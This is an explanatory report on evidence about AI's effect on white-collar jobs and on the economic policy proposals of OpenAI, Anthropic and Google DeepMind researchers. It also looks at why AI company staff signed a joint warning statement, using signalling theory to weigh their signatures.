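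Unemployment and layoff figures would not reveal jobs that employers never filled. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the signatory Gina Raimondo, tried to count those jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs by the researchers' definition, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. The estimate also assumes that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old rate, which was not guaranteed.

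Labour's share of national income, which workers receive as pay and benefits, could fall even if nobody lost a job. Suppose workers receive 60 of every 100 dollars that an economy produces. If AI raises output to 110 and the owners of capital take the whole increase, labour's share drops from 60 percent to under 55. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) includes a similar outcome in the most severe of its four scenarios for the next 30 years, in which all the extra income goes to capital and 6 percent fewer people work. A falling share would be weak evidence about AI by itself, because the share in the United States had already declined in the 2000s, long before ChatGPT, and economists still disagree about why.

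### Evidence from company staff, and who can check it

Frontier AI developers supplied more of this evidence than the studies' author lists show. Three of the four people who developed the exposure measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use worked at OpenAI. Anthropic supplied the data that distinguish handing a task to AI from working on it with AI. So although the study comes from a university and uses independent payroll data, it classifies occupations largely with the companies' ratings and data. The exposure ratings are easy to test against other measures, as the researchers did. Anthropic's data on the two kinds of use are harder to replace, and the researchers' main evidence about how AI might be causing the decline depends on them.

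Outsiders can check about half of Anthropic's study. The household survey, the task database and the theoretical ratings are all public, so any economist with the occupation scores can redo the unemployment comparison. Anthropic also publishes summaries of the usage data, which Edlich and Slok used. But outsiders cannot read the conversations to check whether Claude classified them correctly. Massenkoff and McCrory both signed "We Must Act Now", though their main finding gives little support to their chief executive's warning about jobs. TechInformed reported that they had to correct a chart of young workers' job starts because the labels for the exposed and unexposed groups were swapped.

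The payroll study also relies on confidential data. The records come from ADP, which may review the paper to prevent disclosure of confidential information and which supports Brynjolfsson's laboratory financially. But the laboratory posts public, downloadable results by occupation every month, and the researchers offer their code on request. They have reported that their estimates comparing workers within the same firm became more sensitive after they improved their data processing. The Yale lab and Fairlie and Wu, who find the least effect on jobs, do not depend on any of the AI companies for their basic employment data.

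### Three forecasts that measure different things

In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to an earlier version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's (2025) study. The number of young workers in exposed occupations, a rough proxy for the people he meant, has fallen by about 3 percent a year since late 2022. To reach half its 2022 level by May 2030, it would have to fall by about 14 percent a year from now on. That is possible if AI improves quickly and employers adopt it quickly, but it would be a break from the present trend.

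Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026), for *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that Amodei's claim was "still unrealistic", though he took its deadline to be "a couple of years", which is shorter than the one Amodei gave. Acemoglu himself estimated that 10 percent of tasks or jobs "can be done by AI" within ten years. Guggenheim summarized this as 10 percent job displacement, which is a stronger claim, because a job that AI can do may survive if customers prefer a person, the law requires one, or the employer is slow to change.

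Acemoglu's figure would be larger than Amodei's if it measured job losses. Ten percent of all American jobs is about 16 million. Half of entry-level white-collar jobs is about 4 million, assuming a quarter of the 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the Burning Glass count are entry-level. Acemoglu is the sceptic, and his figure sounds smaller because it is a share of a much larger total. It implies less harm only because it describes what AI could do, rather than how many jobs will be lost. He nonetheless said that the disruption would be "huge" and that the acceleration in AI around the start of 2026 had surprised him.

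In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists about AI's net effect on jobs. Platformer reports that most did not expect a net loss, with eight expecting no change, three expecting gains and five expecting losses. These results don't conflict with either man's number. If AI eliminates 4 million jobs and creates 4 million others, the net change is zero, but 4 million people still need new work.

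### The argument from speed

Someone can accept all of the evidence above and still want governments to act now. The argument for doing so has four premises:

- AI may become able to do a large share of paid work within about ten years.
- It could then displace workers faster than governments can build institutions to help them.
- Clear evidence of the damage would arrive too late to begin preparing.
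- Preparing now would do less harm than being caught unprepared.

Smith disputes the forecasts behind the claim about AI's abilities. He writes that people in the industry expected their inventions to destroy jobs and that "so far they’ve just been wrong." He recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, and that their hiring and pay then boomed. This record is good reason to doubt anyone who gives a date for mass displacement. But the argument depends only on mass displacement being a serious possibility, and Hinton misjudged how hospitals would use AI more than he misjudged its abilities.

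The speed of change matters because labour markets can absorb slow change. Dynan and colleagues point out that if demand for a skill declines gradually, some workers retire and new ones choose other fields, so fewer people lose their jobs than if demand drops sharply. Legislatures tend to be slow. Guggenheim reported in July that many senior Democrats saw no advantage in proposing a law on frontier AI before the next Congress. But Congress can approve emergency payments quickly, as it did in March 2020, when it expanded unemployment benefits within weeks of the pandemic's arrival. Emergency payments can therefore wait for evidence better than retraining systems or tax reform can.

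Massenkoff and McCrory give some support to the claim that proof will come too late. They note that economists still argue over how many jobs America lost to Chinese imports. A slow decline in employment would leave governments time to respond, but the evidence might stay ambiguous for years. They would easily see a sudden collapse, but have little time to act. Yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a change among less than a tenth of their sample within three years of ChatGPT's release. If payroll data keep arriving monthly, governments may get more warning than this claim implies.

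Smith's strongest reply is that a large intervention could leave workers worse off. Employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54, and for young graduates, are about where they were before ChatGPT. He infers that today's AI may already complement workers well, in which case the right course may be to do nothing. He adds that nobody can steer a technology whose uses are still unknown, and gives the example of James Watt, who could not have predicted most of what people would do with steam power.

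The employment rates can't refute an argument about AI systems that do not exist yet, but they do show that the economy is not in an emergency, so governments have time to choose measures carefully. Smith's fear of bad intervention applies much more to directing AI research than to collecting better statistics or preparing unemployment insurance for a surge in claims. Better statistics and insurance preparations would be useful even without large-scale displacement, and Dynan and colleagues likewise favour policies that work across different scenarios. The case for directing AI research is weaker, because a government would have to predict how people will use AI. The payroll study suggests that young workers do worse where people hand whole tasks to AI, but it classifies only uses that already exist.

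## What do OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ask governments to do about the economy?

Before any of their employees signed "We Must Act Now", OpenAI and Anthropic had both published far more detailed economic proposals. OpenAI released "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", a 13-page document with 20 ideas, on 6 April 2026. Anthropic released its Economic Policy Framework, which matches government measures to three levels of unemployment, on 10 June. Both are company positions, though OpenAI calls its ideas a starting point for discussion and Anthropic does not yet recommend specific policies for the worst case. Google DeepMind has left the subject mostly to its researchers.

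### OpenAI's twenty ideas

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists eleven ideas about the economy and nine about safety and oversight. The economic ideas range from giving workers a formal say in how employers use AI to expanding the electricity grid faster. The most ambitious would change who receives the income from AI and who pays the taxes.

OpenAI proposes a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund that would pay its returns directly to citizens, including people who own no shares. The Next Web (2026) reported that AI companies would provide part of the starting capital. OpenAI does not say how much, and in a passage quoted by Moneywise, it leaves governments and the companies to settle the financing. The fund would buy long-term assets in both AI companies and the many firms that use AI.

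Such a fund is attractive because it pays more when profits rise, which may be when wages fall. But the profits have to go to companies the fund owns shares in. If competition drives down the price of AI, most of the gain goes to customers, and the fund could earn little from AI developers even while workers lose their jobs. Owning shares in the firms that use AI reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

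A Fortune (2026) article on Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a similar fund asked who would choose the companies and what would happen if their share prices fell. It also pointed out that a government can own shares in AI companies without those companies paying for any disruption they cause. If the government buys the shares at the market price, taxpayers pay. If a company donates new shares, its existing shareholders bear the cost, because each then owns a smaller part of the company.

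Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on 2 July that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake in the company and wanted other AI developers to do the same. Households might receive their part through "Trump accounts", the new federal investment accounts for children. The talks were at a very early stage, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Free Press Journal reported that the two sides had not agreed final terms.

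A fund would have to be enormous to replace much lost pay. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, so replacing 1 percent of their earnings would take about $120 billion a year. A fund that paid out 4 percent of its value each year would need $3 trillion to cover that. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $50 billion and pay out $2 billion, or about $6 for each American, a year. The payout would be higher if the fund held larger stakes in more companies or if their value grew rapidly, but it would be a long time before such a fund could do more than supplement wages.

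OpenAI's tax proposal starts from the fact that governments depend heavily on taxing work. An American employer pays payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages, or $4,590 a year for an employee earning $60,000, but pays no such tax on a software subscription. If the employer replaces the employee with software, the government loses that money and the employee's own payroll and income taxes, and may have to pay unemployment benefits. Taxes on any resulting increase in the employer's profits would recover some of the loss.

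To make up the difference, OpenAI suggests taxing capital more. Its options, quoted in Fortune (2026), are higher capital gains taxes on the richest, higher corporate income taxes, and "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns". It also mentions "taxes related to automated labor". City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’* presented this as a demand, but OpenAI wrote only about "exploring" it.

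Unlike the other options, a tax on automated labour directly raises the cost of replacing a worker. In 2017 Bill Gates proposed that governments tax a robot much as they tax the employee whose job it takes. The difficulty is defining what to tax. A tax based on lost jobs would fall on a bank that dismisses 50 clerks and installs an AI agent, but not on a new bank that uses the same agent and never hires any clerks. It would therefore miss the jobs that employers never fill, which is where the payroll evidence shows the clearest change. Taxes on profits and capital gains avoid this problem, though they do less to discourage employers from replacing workers.

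### Automatic triggers and a shorter week

OpenAI asks governments first to make existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance and food assistance, work properly on a large scale. It then asks them to pass a law in advance that provides extra cash, training and wage insurance, which would "expand when AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". The law has to specify a statistic, the level at which payments start and the level at which they end. Once it has passed, help can begin without another vote.

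Congress has used such a trigger since 1970, when it created the Extended Benefits programme, which lengthens unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. Anthropic (2026) notes in its framework that these triggers can take effect late and unevenly, and that Congress has still repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. A good trigger therefore depends on the right statistic, but OpenAI's summary gives neither a statistic nor a level. The phrase "AI-driven" is also a problem, because economists cannot yet separate AI's effect on employment from that of interest rates or a weak market for graduates. A trigger that required proof of AI's role might never take effect. One based on overall unemployment would be much easier to run. It would also start payments in an ordinary recession, but workers who lose their jobs then need help too.

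The proposed pilots of a 32-hour week are part of what OpenAI calls "efficiency dividends", which would give workers part of AI's productivity gains as higher pay, better benefits or time off. The engineering institution IET reported that workers would keep full pay during the shorter week. Someone who moves from 40 hours to 32 works a fifth less, so output per hour must rise by 25 percent to keep total output the same. A pilot could show whether AI raises productivity that much in a particular workplace. If it does not, the employer has to accept less output or pay for more staff.

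Such pilots would help people who keep their jobs. They could also preserve some jobs, if an employer that needs fewer hours of work shortened everyone's week instead of dismissing a fifth of its staff. But that employer would save nothing on wages, and a competitor that dismissed people would have lower costs. A voluntary pilot is therefore a poor guide to what employers would do under pressure to cut costs.

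OpenAI has committed itself to few of these proposals. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026), the web page that introduces the document, describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". The company offered fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models, and by 9 June it had received more than 400 responses. In its general policy agenda, published on 3 June, OpenAI (2026) writes "We support" of worker training, AI literacy and local AI hubs, but lists the wealth fund, tax changes and adaptive safety nets as things that a future agenda "contemplates". The agenda's section on data centres favours "industry-neutral and predictable tax and incentive frameworks", which would be hard to combine with a special tax on AI returns.

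The OpenAI Foundation has promised more money. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Wojciech Zaremba announced an initial $250 million for measuring AI's economic effects, helping workers through the transition and developing ways to share the gains. Zaremba also signed "We Must Act Now". He and Siddarth are interested in expanded wage insurance and in wealth funds like Norway's, whose returns help fund the government's budget, and Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend. They also suggest taxes whose rates change automatically with the economy, such as a surcharge on profits that might rise by one percentage point for every point that labour's share of income falls. Revenue would then grow with the need for it, as spending does under a benefit trigger.

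### Anthropic's plan for 5 percent unemployment

Anthropic's framework begins with three measures that it recommends whatever happens. The first is more money for statistical agencies, together with rules requiring AI developers, including Anthropic, and other firms to report how they deploy AI and how this affects workers. The second is a small government unit to track AI across the economy, sector by sector. The third is modern computer systems for unemployment insurance. Many states still use old systems that took months to deliver emergency benefits in the pandemic and made billions of dollars in improper payments. These modest requests fit the present evidence best, because better data and faster payments would be useful even if AI displaced few people.

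The rest of the framework depends mainly on the unemployment rate. The first scenario is about 5 percent unemployment "with churn", meaning that the overall rate looks normal while many people change jobs or see their skills lose value. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in October 2026, so this scenario is the closest to the present, and its measures are the ones Anthropic wants soon.

Anthropic's main proposal is a capital account for every American. It would make the new federal accounts for children permanent, then extend them to young adults entering work and employees in the jobs most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Holders could withdraw money for retraining or moving house. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, and Anthropic would let them hold equity in AI companies too.

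Anthropic admits that this "does not cushion near-term displacement". At a return of 5 percent a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $1,280 after five years and $2,400 after 18. An account opened this year would do almost nothing to help a worker who loses a job in 2031, unless the government put in far more than $1,000. The accounts make more sense as a way to spread ownership before AI raises share prices, which is why Anthropic wants to start them before any visible disruption.

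Wage insurance helps sooner, by paying displaced workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. If someone who earned $60,000 can find only a $40,000 job, a scheme that covers half the loss pays $10,000 a year, which brings their income to $50,000 while they learn the new job. The payments are usually capped and last for a limited time. They stop people from holding out for their old salary while their skills become outdated.

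Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside the framework, describes a more generous version that pays the whole difference between the old and new salaries. Full coverage would protect workers better but give them less reason to look for a well-paid job, because this worker would have the same income from a $40,000 job as from a $55,000 one. The cap and time limit in Anthropic's framework reduce that problem.

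The evidence on wage insurance is mixed. According to Anthropic, American research suggests that it gets enough people back to work to pay for itself, by reducing spending on unemployment benefits and raising income tax revenue. Studies in Canada and Germany found less encouraging results. Wage insurance also helps only people who find another job. OpenAI lists it among the payments that would expand after a trigger, whereas Anthropic would introduce it in a normal labour market. Anthropic's timing is better, because the scheme works best while employers are still hiring.

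Anthropic also proposes tax credits for companies that adopt AI and move their workers into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. This is a mild form of steering, because it makes keeping workers cheaper without telling developers what to build. The company concedes that such credits can support unproductive firms and invite fraud. They can also reward employers for keeping people they would have kept anyway. Anthropic's remaining proposals for this scenario include easier entry into licensed occupations, training grants and better systems for matching people to jobs. It acknowledges that traditional government retraining has a mixed record and says that shorter programmes tied to particular employers have done better.

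### What changes at 10 percent and beyond

In Anthropic's second scenario, unemployment is about 10 percent, as in the worst months of the Great Recession. For this scenario, Anthropic mainly recommends paying unemployment insurance for longer, with the extension starting automatically and on the same terms in every state. It also recommends help for workers in badly affected industries and a monthly "basic needs" payment for people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job.

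The plan could fail to help new graduates. They usually do not qualify for unemployment insurance because they have not worked long enough, and most evidence of harm so far concerns young people in exposed occupations. Yet Anthropic would start the payment only when national unemployment was more than twice its present level, and young workers are too few to push the rate anywhere near 10 percent by themselves.

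The unemployment rate can also fall without anyone finding a job, because it counts only people who are looking for work. In a labour force of 170 million, 10 percent unemployment means 17 million people. If 5 million of them give up looking, the official rate drops to 7.3 percent. Anthropic acknowledges this type of problem and tells governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income as well. It does not say what should happen if those measures worsen while the unemployment rate does not.

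In the 10 percent scenario, if the economy cannot adapt fast enough, Anthropic would back rules and incentives for individual firms that "manage the pace of displacement". It would therefore accept rules that slow its own customers' use of AI to replace staff. It insists that the rules apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. "We Must Act Now" asks for steering before the harm is clear, while Anthropic would hold back its strongest form of steering until many people had lost their jobs. By then employers would have reorganised around the new systems, and slowing further displacement would not bring back the jobs already lost.

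The third scenario is unemployment "exceeding historical peaks", but Anthropic gives no figure. The monthly rate reached 14.8 percent in April 2020, while economists estimate that the rate was about 25 percent in 1933. At 18 percent unemployment, a government following the framework would not know which set of measures applied.

In this scenario, governments would have to replace incomes for years. Anthropic would keep extending unemployment benefits but gradually move everyone towards the same basic payment, because it becomes harder to justify basing payments on a salary last earned several years ago. It would raise the caps on wage insurance and lengthen the payments, though that would do little for people who cannot find any job. It would also spend public money on care, education and similar work, where staff are already short. On the larger question of how to share the economy's income,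 Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies", but it lists candidates, including universal basic income, wealth funds, shares for workers in AI companies, and higher taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use.

New taxes might become necessary if income shifts from labour to capital. Suppose a government takes 25 percent of labour income and 15 percent of capital income. If labour receives $60 of every $100, the government collects $21. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, a Chinese account by 赵 of a September event at Harvard, reports that Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said there that labour's share could fall by about 15 percentage points in an extreme case. Labour would then receive $45, and the government would collect $19.50. The economy would have to grow by about 8 percent to keep revenue unchanged. That is easy in a boom, but it would be harder to support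 the many more people who would need help at the same time.

Anthropic's framework lists a levy on AI use, but only as a possibility. A government could base the levy on computing power, revenue or tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Giving his own opinion at Harvard, McCrory compared a token tax to taxes on carbon and tobacco, as a way to discourage excessive adoption. The comparison is imperfect because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, while a token taxed at the same rate may help a nurse write up notes or replace a call-centre worker. McCrory also said that present use of AI looks more like support for skilled workers than full automation. If that is right, a token tax today would fall mostly on uses that complement workers.

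### How far Amodei goes

Amodei's essay, which also covers regulation, science, civil liberties and foreign policy, argues that powerful AI may weaken the usual trade-off between growth and redistribution. Governments normally worry that higher taxes will slow growth, but if AI makes growth very fast, they can tolerate some inefficiency to share the gains. He therefore wants governments to "readily accept the costs" of wage insurance, retention credits and similar measures.

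The argument depends on the boom happening. If AI displaces many workers without raising output much, governments would face higher costs and have little extra income to tax. Anthropic's framework allows for this possibility and says governments short of money might have to rely on regulation, private insurance or existing budgets.

For permanent displacement, Amodei suggests long-term income support such as universal basic income, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. This is slightly more definite than Anthropic's framework, but neither text gives a tax rate. Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but a legislator could not tell from this whether it would support or oppose a particular bill.

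In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company page that shares a title with Amodei's essay, Anthropic pledges $200 million for an Economic Futures Research Fund, which will pay for trials and evaluations of promising policies, and $150 million for a national fellowship programme for people early in their careers who help communities benefit from AI. Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* that the company gave few details about the research fund on the day of the announcement. Good trials could be worth much more than they cost if they settle whether wage insurance works for people displaced by AI. They would need to begin soon, because a trial that follows workers for several years may produce its results after the disruption has started.

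Anthropic does not appear to have revised the framework since July, but it has added a model of the American economy in 2030 that helps show when the more drastic measures would be needed. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI roughly doubles the normal rate of growth. Knowledge workers lose wages and job prospects only in scenarios where growth is faster than any on record. By Anthropic's own modelling, the framework's third scenario therefore requires record growth. A government that doubts such growth is coming could reasonably adopt the measures for the first two scenarios and leave those for the third for later study.

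### Google DeepMind's researchers and the negative income tax

Google DeepMind appears to have issued no company programme comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote the opening essay for the DeepMind Institute, the company's outlet for essays on AGI, but the economic proposals there come from two of its economists. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies by how well each would protect people's welfare and their say in democratic decisions, how feasible it is, and whether it would still work if AI developed differently than governments expected.

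A longer research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 measures and recommends a "least regret" strategy, meaning one that governments would not regret adopting however AI turned out. Governments would introduce it in phases, with a negative income tax at its centre and targeted industrial policy in support. The assessment used an automated method with several software agents, so its rankings are closer to structured judgement than to evidence from trials.

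Under a negative income tax, the tax authority pays people with low incomes instead of taxing them. Suppose the government pays $12,000 a year to people with no earnings and reduces the payment by 50 cents for each dollar they earn. Someone who earns $10,000 gets $7,000 and has $17,000 in total. Earning more always raises a person's total income, but only by 50 cents per dollar until earnings reach $24,000, when the payment ends.

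This design avoids several problems with the other companies' proposals. It needs no unemployment threshold, because payments rise as soon as someone's income falls, provided the tax authority pays quickly. Nobody has to prove that AI caused a job loss. It would also cover the graduate who never found a first job and the programmer who now works part-time in a shop. But it would be expensive, because it would support everyone on a low income, not only those displaced by AI. It would also do little for a worker whose salary fell from $90,000 to $45,000, whom wage insurance would help.

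### Who pays, and how much

The proposals are easiest to compare by when each would start and who would pay for it. Anthropic's $350 million supports its framework as a whole rather than any one scenario.

| Proposal | Trigger | Main measures | Who would pay | What the company commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thresholds of "AI-driven disruption", with no figure, for the extra safety net | Public wealth fund, taxes on capital, cash and wage insurance, 32-hour pilots | Owners of capital through taxes, AI companies as part-funders of the wealth fund, employers for shorter hours | Grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in model credits; a stake of up to 5 percent under discussion in July |
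| Anthropic, first scenario | About 5 percent unemployment | Capital accounts, wage insurance, retention credits, training | Government, possibly with equity in AI companies for the accounts | $200 million for research and $150 million for fellowships |
| Anthropic, second scenario | About 10 percent unemployment | Longer unemployment insurance, basic needs payments, rules on the pace of displacement | Mainly government | Support for rules that apply to all firms |
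| Anthropic, third scenario | Unemployment above historical peaks | Long-term income support; basic income and wealth funds as candidates | Possible taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use | A "fair share", with no amount |
| Google DeepMind's researchers | Low personal income | Negative income tax, targeted industrial policy | Government | Nothing, since the researchers do not bind the company |

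OpenAI and Anthropic both want wage insurance, some form of public ownership in AI's gains, and taxes that depend less on wages if labour's share of income falls. Anthropic is more precise about when governments should act and more open about the weak evidence for some of its measures. OpenAI is more willing to discuss a tax shift and a wealth fund now, while Anthropic leaves most new taxes to its third scenario. Under both companies' proposals, governments would pay the most, and the companies' own contributions would depend on laws not yet passed.

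The American labour force is about 170 million people, so 10 percent unemployment would mean about 17 million unemployed. Anthropic's $350 million comes to about $21 for each of them, or about $35 with the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million added. Paying each unemployed person $400 a week would cost $6.8 billion a week, and Anthropic's money would cover less than nine hours of those payments.

Anthropic's $350 million is for research and fellowships, not unemployment relief, so it serves here only to indicate the scale of the problem. Even a hundred times as much would pay for the second scenario for at most a few weeks. The tax rates and equity stakes that the companies have not specified therefore matter far more than their pledges.

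## Why do company staff sign, and how much should a signature persuade?

Employees who signed "We Must Act Now" did not have to endorse any of the taxes, funds or payments their companies had proposed. Their signatures are useful mainly as evidence of what people close to the technology believe. How persuasive the signatures should be depends on why the employees signed, and on whether they would have signed even if they thought large-scale displacement was unlikely.

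### What signatories say

The organisers' launch announcement quotes six signatories. Only one of them, Korinek, works for a frontier AI developer. His reason for signing is that governments can't wait for proof, because institutions take too long to build. He was interested in AI long before he took the job. Sablik (2025) reports in *Anton Korinek*, an interview for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that he taught himself programming and studied neural networks as a teenager in Austria. Cunningham, who has left OpenAI, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that he wanted "a coordinated effort to bring clarity to a confusing situation". The announcement does not quote Friar, Chatterji, Barak or Dean.

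In issue 467 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark called joint statements like *Pacing the Frontier* "an essential prerequisite" for dealing with problems that companies and governments can solve only together. In issue 464, he discussed the Remote Labor Index, which counts how many real freelance projects AI agents complete successfully. The best score had risen from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, and Clark asked what would happen to online employment if it reached 80 percent. He bets that AI's economic abilities are growing faster than people can find work at which they still have an advantage. This goes further than his employer, which does not say which of its economic scenarios is more likely, as Fortune (2026) reported. But Clark did not mention "We Must Act Now" in any issue from 464 to 467, so the views he gave there only suggest why he signed it.

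Within two weeks of the launch, Peter McCrory published an essay on X arguing that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he expected AI to cause no visible rise in joblessness over the following twelve months. McCrory also wrote that the change could be far more drastic if AI begins to automate innovation itself. He could therefore sign a statement about what may happen in ten years while expecting very little change in one. Anyone who saw only his signature would probably have thought he was more worried than he is.

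In Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, Dean Ball wrote that he joined OpenAI because his ideas about how AI companies should govern themselves would stay "hopelessly abstract" until he worked inside one. This doesn't fully explain why he signed.

Staff gave many more reasons for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. That statement is about the speed of AI research, not jobs, but Clark, Barak, Ball and Zaremba signed both. A copy of the list from 28 July 2026 has 1,134 signatories, 70 of whom left comments. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that recent progress had been a shock even after three years of evaluating what AI can do. Alex Cloud of Anthropic said he wrote his own code a year ago and now only gives Claude instructions. A few people mentioned the economy. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic listed labour markets among the things too important to leave to voluntary commitments, and Nate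 Kratzer of Meta wanted more time for society to absorb economic shocks.

Some of these signatories wanted to make their concern known rather than supply evidence. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help create "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows that everyone else sees the problem. Jeff Klingner of Google argued that companies and countries can coordinate a slowdown only once each knows that the others want one too. On this view, a signature can be useful even if it changes nobody's opinion about AI, because it helps people who already agree act together.

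### Motives that others attribute to them

Closeness to the technology is a well-documented motive for signing, because staff such as Rahtz and Cloud describe it themselves. Silicon Canals accepts that this closeness may give staff a clearer view of where AI is heading, but warns that their employers have strong incentives to sell AI quickly. Closeness is a better reason to trust staff on what models will be able to do than on how many employers will replace workers with AI.

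Conscience is a documented motive for some individuals. Swante Scholz of Google wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he worried his own company was making catastrophic risks more likely. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* quotes Anthropic employees who answered an internal survey, one of whom felt they came to work "to put myself out of a job". The employees were not writing for the public, so they had little reason to posture. But worrying about their own prospects is different from feeling responsible for other people's, and nothing shows whether they signed either statement.

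Some staff may sign to improve their professional standing, though this is an inference. An in-house economist who may one day return to a university has reason to appear on a list with 16 Nobel laureates. Futurism similarly says that some people who resign from AI companies over safety are advertising themselves or their next start-up. Few people would admit to this motive, so its absence from their accounts proves little. The motive would apply equally to the professors who signed.

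There is evidence that company staff are wealthy, but the claim that wealth influences their decision to sign is an inference. Derek Thompson, a journalist who interviewed Clark in March 2026, reports that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue rose from $9 billion in December 2025 to over $20 billion in March. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. A few days before the launch of "We Must Act Now", employees of Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation attended an event in San Francisco called "What should we do with all this money?" Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Clark, have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The pledge makes personal greed a less likely explanation for Clark's signature, though someone who plans to give away a lot of money also wants the shares to do well.

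Observers draw opposite conclusions from these financial ties. The newsletter writer saanyaojha, in *Please Look Up*, finds the warnings more believable because they come from people "whose careers depend on AI succeeding". According to the AI Now Institute, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, mocked an earlier warning, from 2023, that AI might cause human extinction as technology leaders overpromising their product. "We Must Act Now" offers some support for both views. A shareholder could welcome its opening sentence, on how powerful AI may become, but worry about its call for guardrails.

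There is some evidence that staff sign out of loyalty to their company's strategy. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI first set out OpenAI's position in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, then wrote that he strongly agreed. His colleague Joseph Krisciunas gave what he called a conflicted endorsement, because he opposes regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. For "We Must Act Now", loyalty can only be inferred. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published longer proposals in the same spirit, so their employees could sign without departing from company policy, whether they did so out of loyalty or had argued for that policy in the first place.

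### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists can judge a statement without deciding whether the speaker was sincere. They call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, it binds nobody and it cannot be verified. Amodei's public remarks show how easily such talk can shift. Lichtenberg reports that in May 2026 Amodei described automation as multiplying what people can produce, and that in June he said lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

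In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can carry information if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing, and that it carries less as their interests diverge. Suppose the coming displacement has a size between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and a government wants its preparations to match. An insider knows the size but always wants preparations 10 points larger than the government does. If the government believed whatever number it heard, an insider who knew the size was 40 would say 50. The government would learn to discount the numbers, and insiders would exaggerate more, until the numbers carried no information.

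A vaguer message would still be credible. Suppose the insider says only whether the size is below or above 30. The government then prepares for the middle of the reported range, which is 15 or 65. An insider who knows that the size is exactly 30 wants preparations of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so they gain nothing by lying. Insiders who know a smaller figure prefer 15, and those who know a larger one prefer 65, so they all tell the truth. But if the insider wanted 25 points more than the government, the government should ignore even this message.

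The organisers of "We Must Act Now" had another reason to be vague, because they wanted people who disagree to sign. Still, the model suggests that governments would not necessarily have learned more from a more exact warning by company staff. The model also assumes that the government knows which way the insider leans. This is hard to know with AI staff, because their companies can gain from alarm about AI as well as from reassurance.

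A costly signal is a statement or act that is informative because someone who did not believe it would be unlikely to make the sacrifice it requires. The idea owes much to Michael Spence, one of the Nobel laureates who signed "We Must Act Now". In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), he showed that employers could infer from a degree that a worker was capable, even if the worker had learned nothing useful, provided that capable people found it easier to get one. The sacrifice makes a signal informative only if it deters people who would otherwise fake it.

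Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, sent a signal of this kind in September 2026, although his subject was human extinction, not jobs. He had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July with hundreds of colleagues. He then resigned after four months at the company, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Someone who thought talk of the danger was marketing would probably have waited. His resignation is much better evidence of sincerity than his signature was, even though he still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and gained publicity, with more than 115 million views.

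Giving up his shares showed that Coxon was sincere, but it did not show that he was right or make his claims easier for outsiders to check. Fortune (2026) objected that his post offered no proof and no specific examples that the public or regulators could act on.

Signing a joint statement carries little risk, partly because the signatories share whatever risk there is. A critic writing for CASMI, an AI safety centre at Northwestern University, complained about this in 2024, when former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking for protection for people who speak out. The critic would have been "more moved" if they had first stood up on their own. An employer can punish one employee for an unwelcome opinion much more easily than it can punish hundreds, so people who fear for their jobs prefer to sign together, and each signature then reveals less about the signer.

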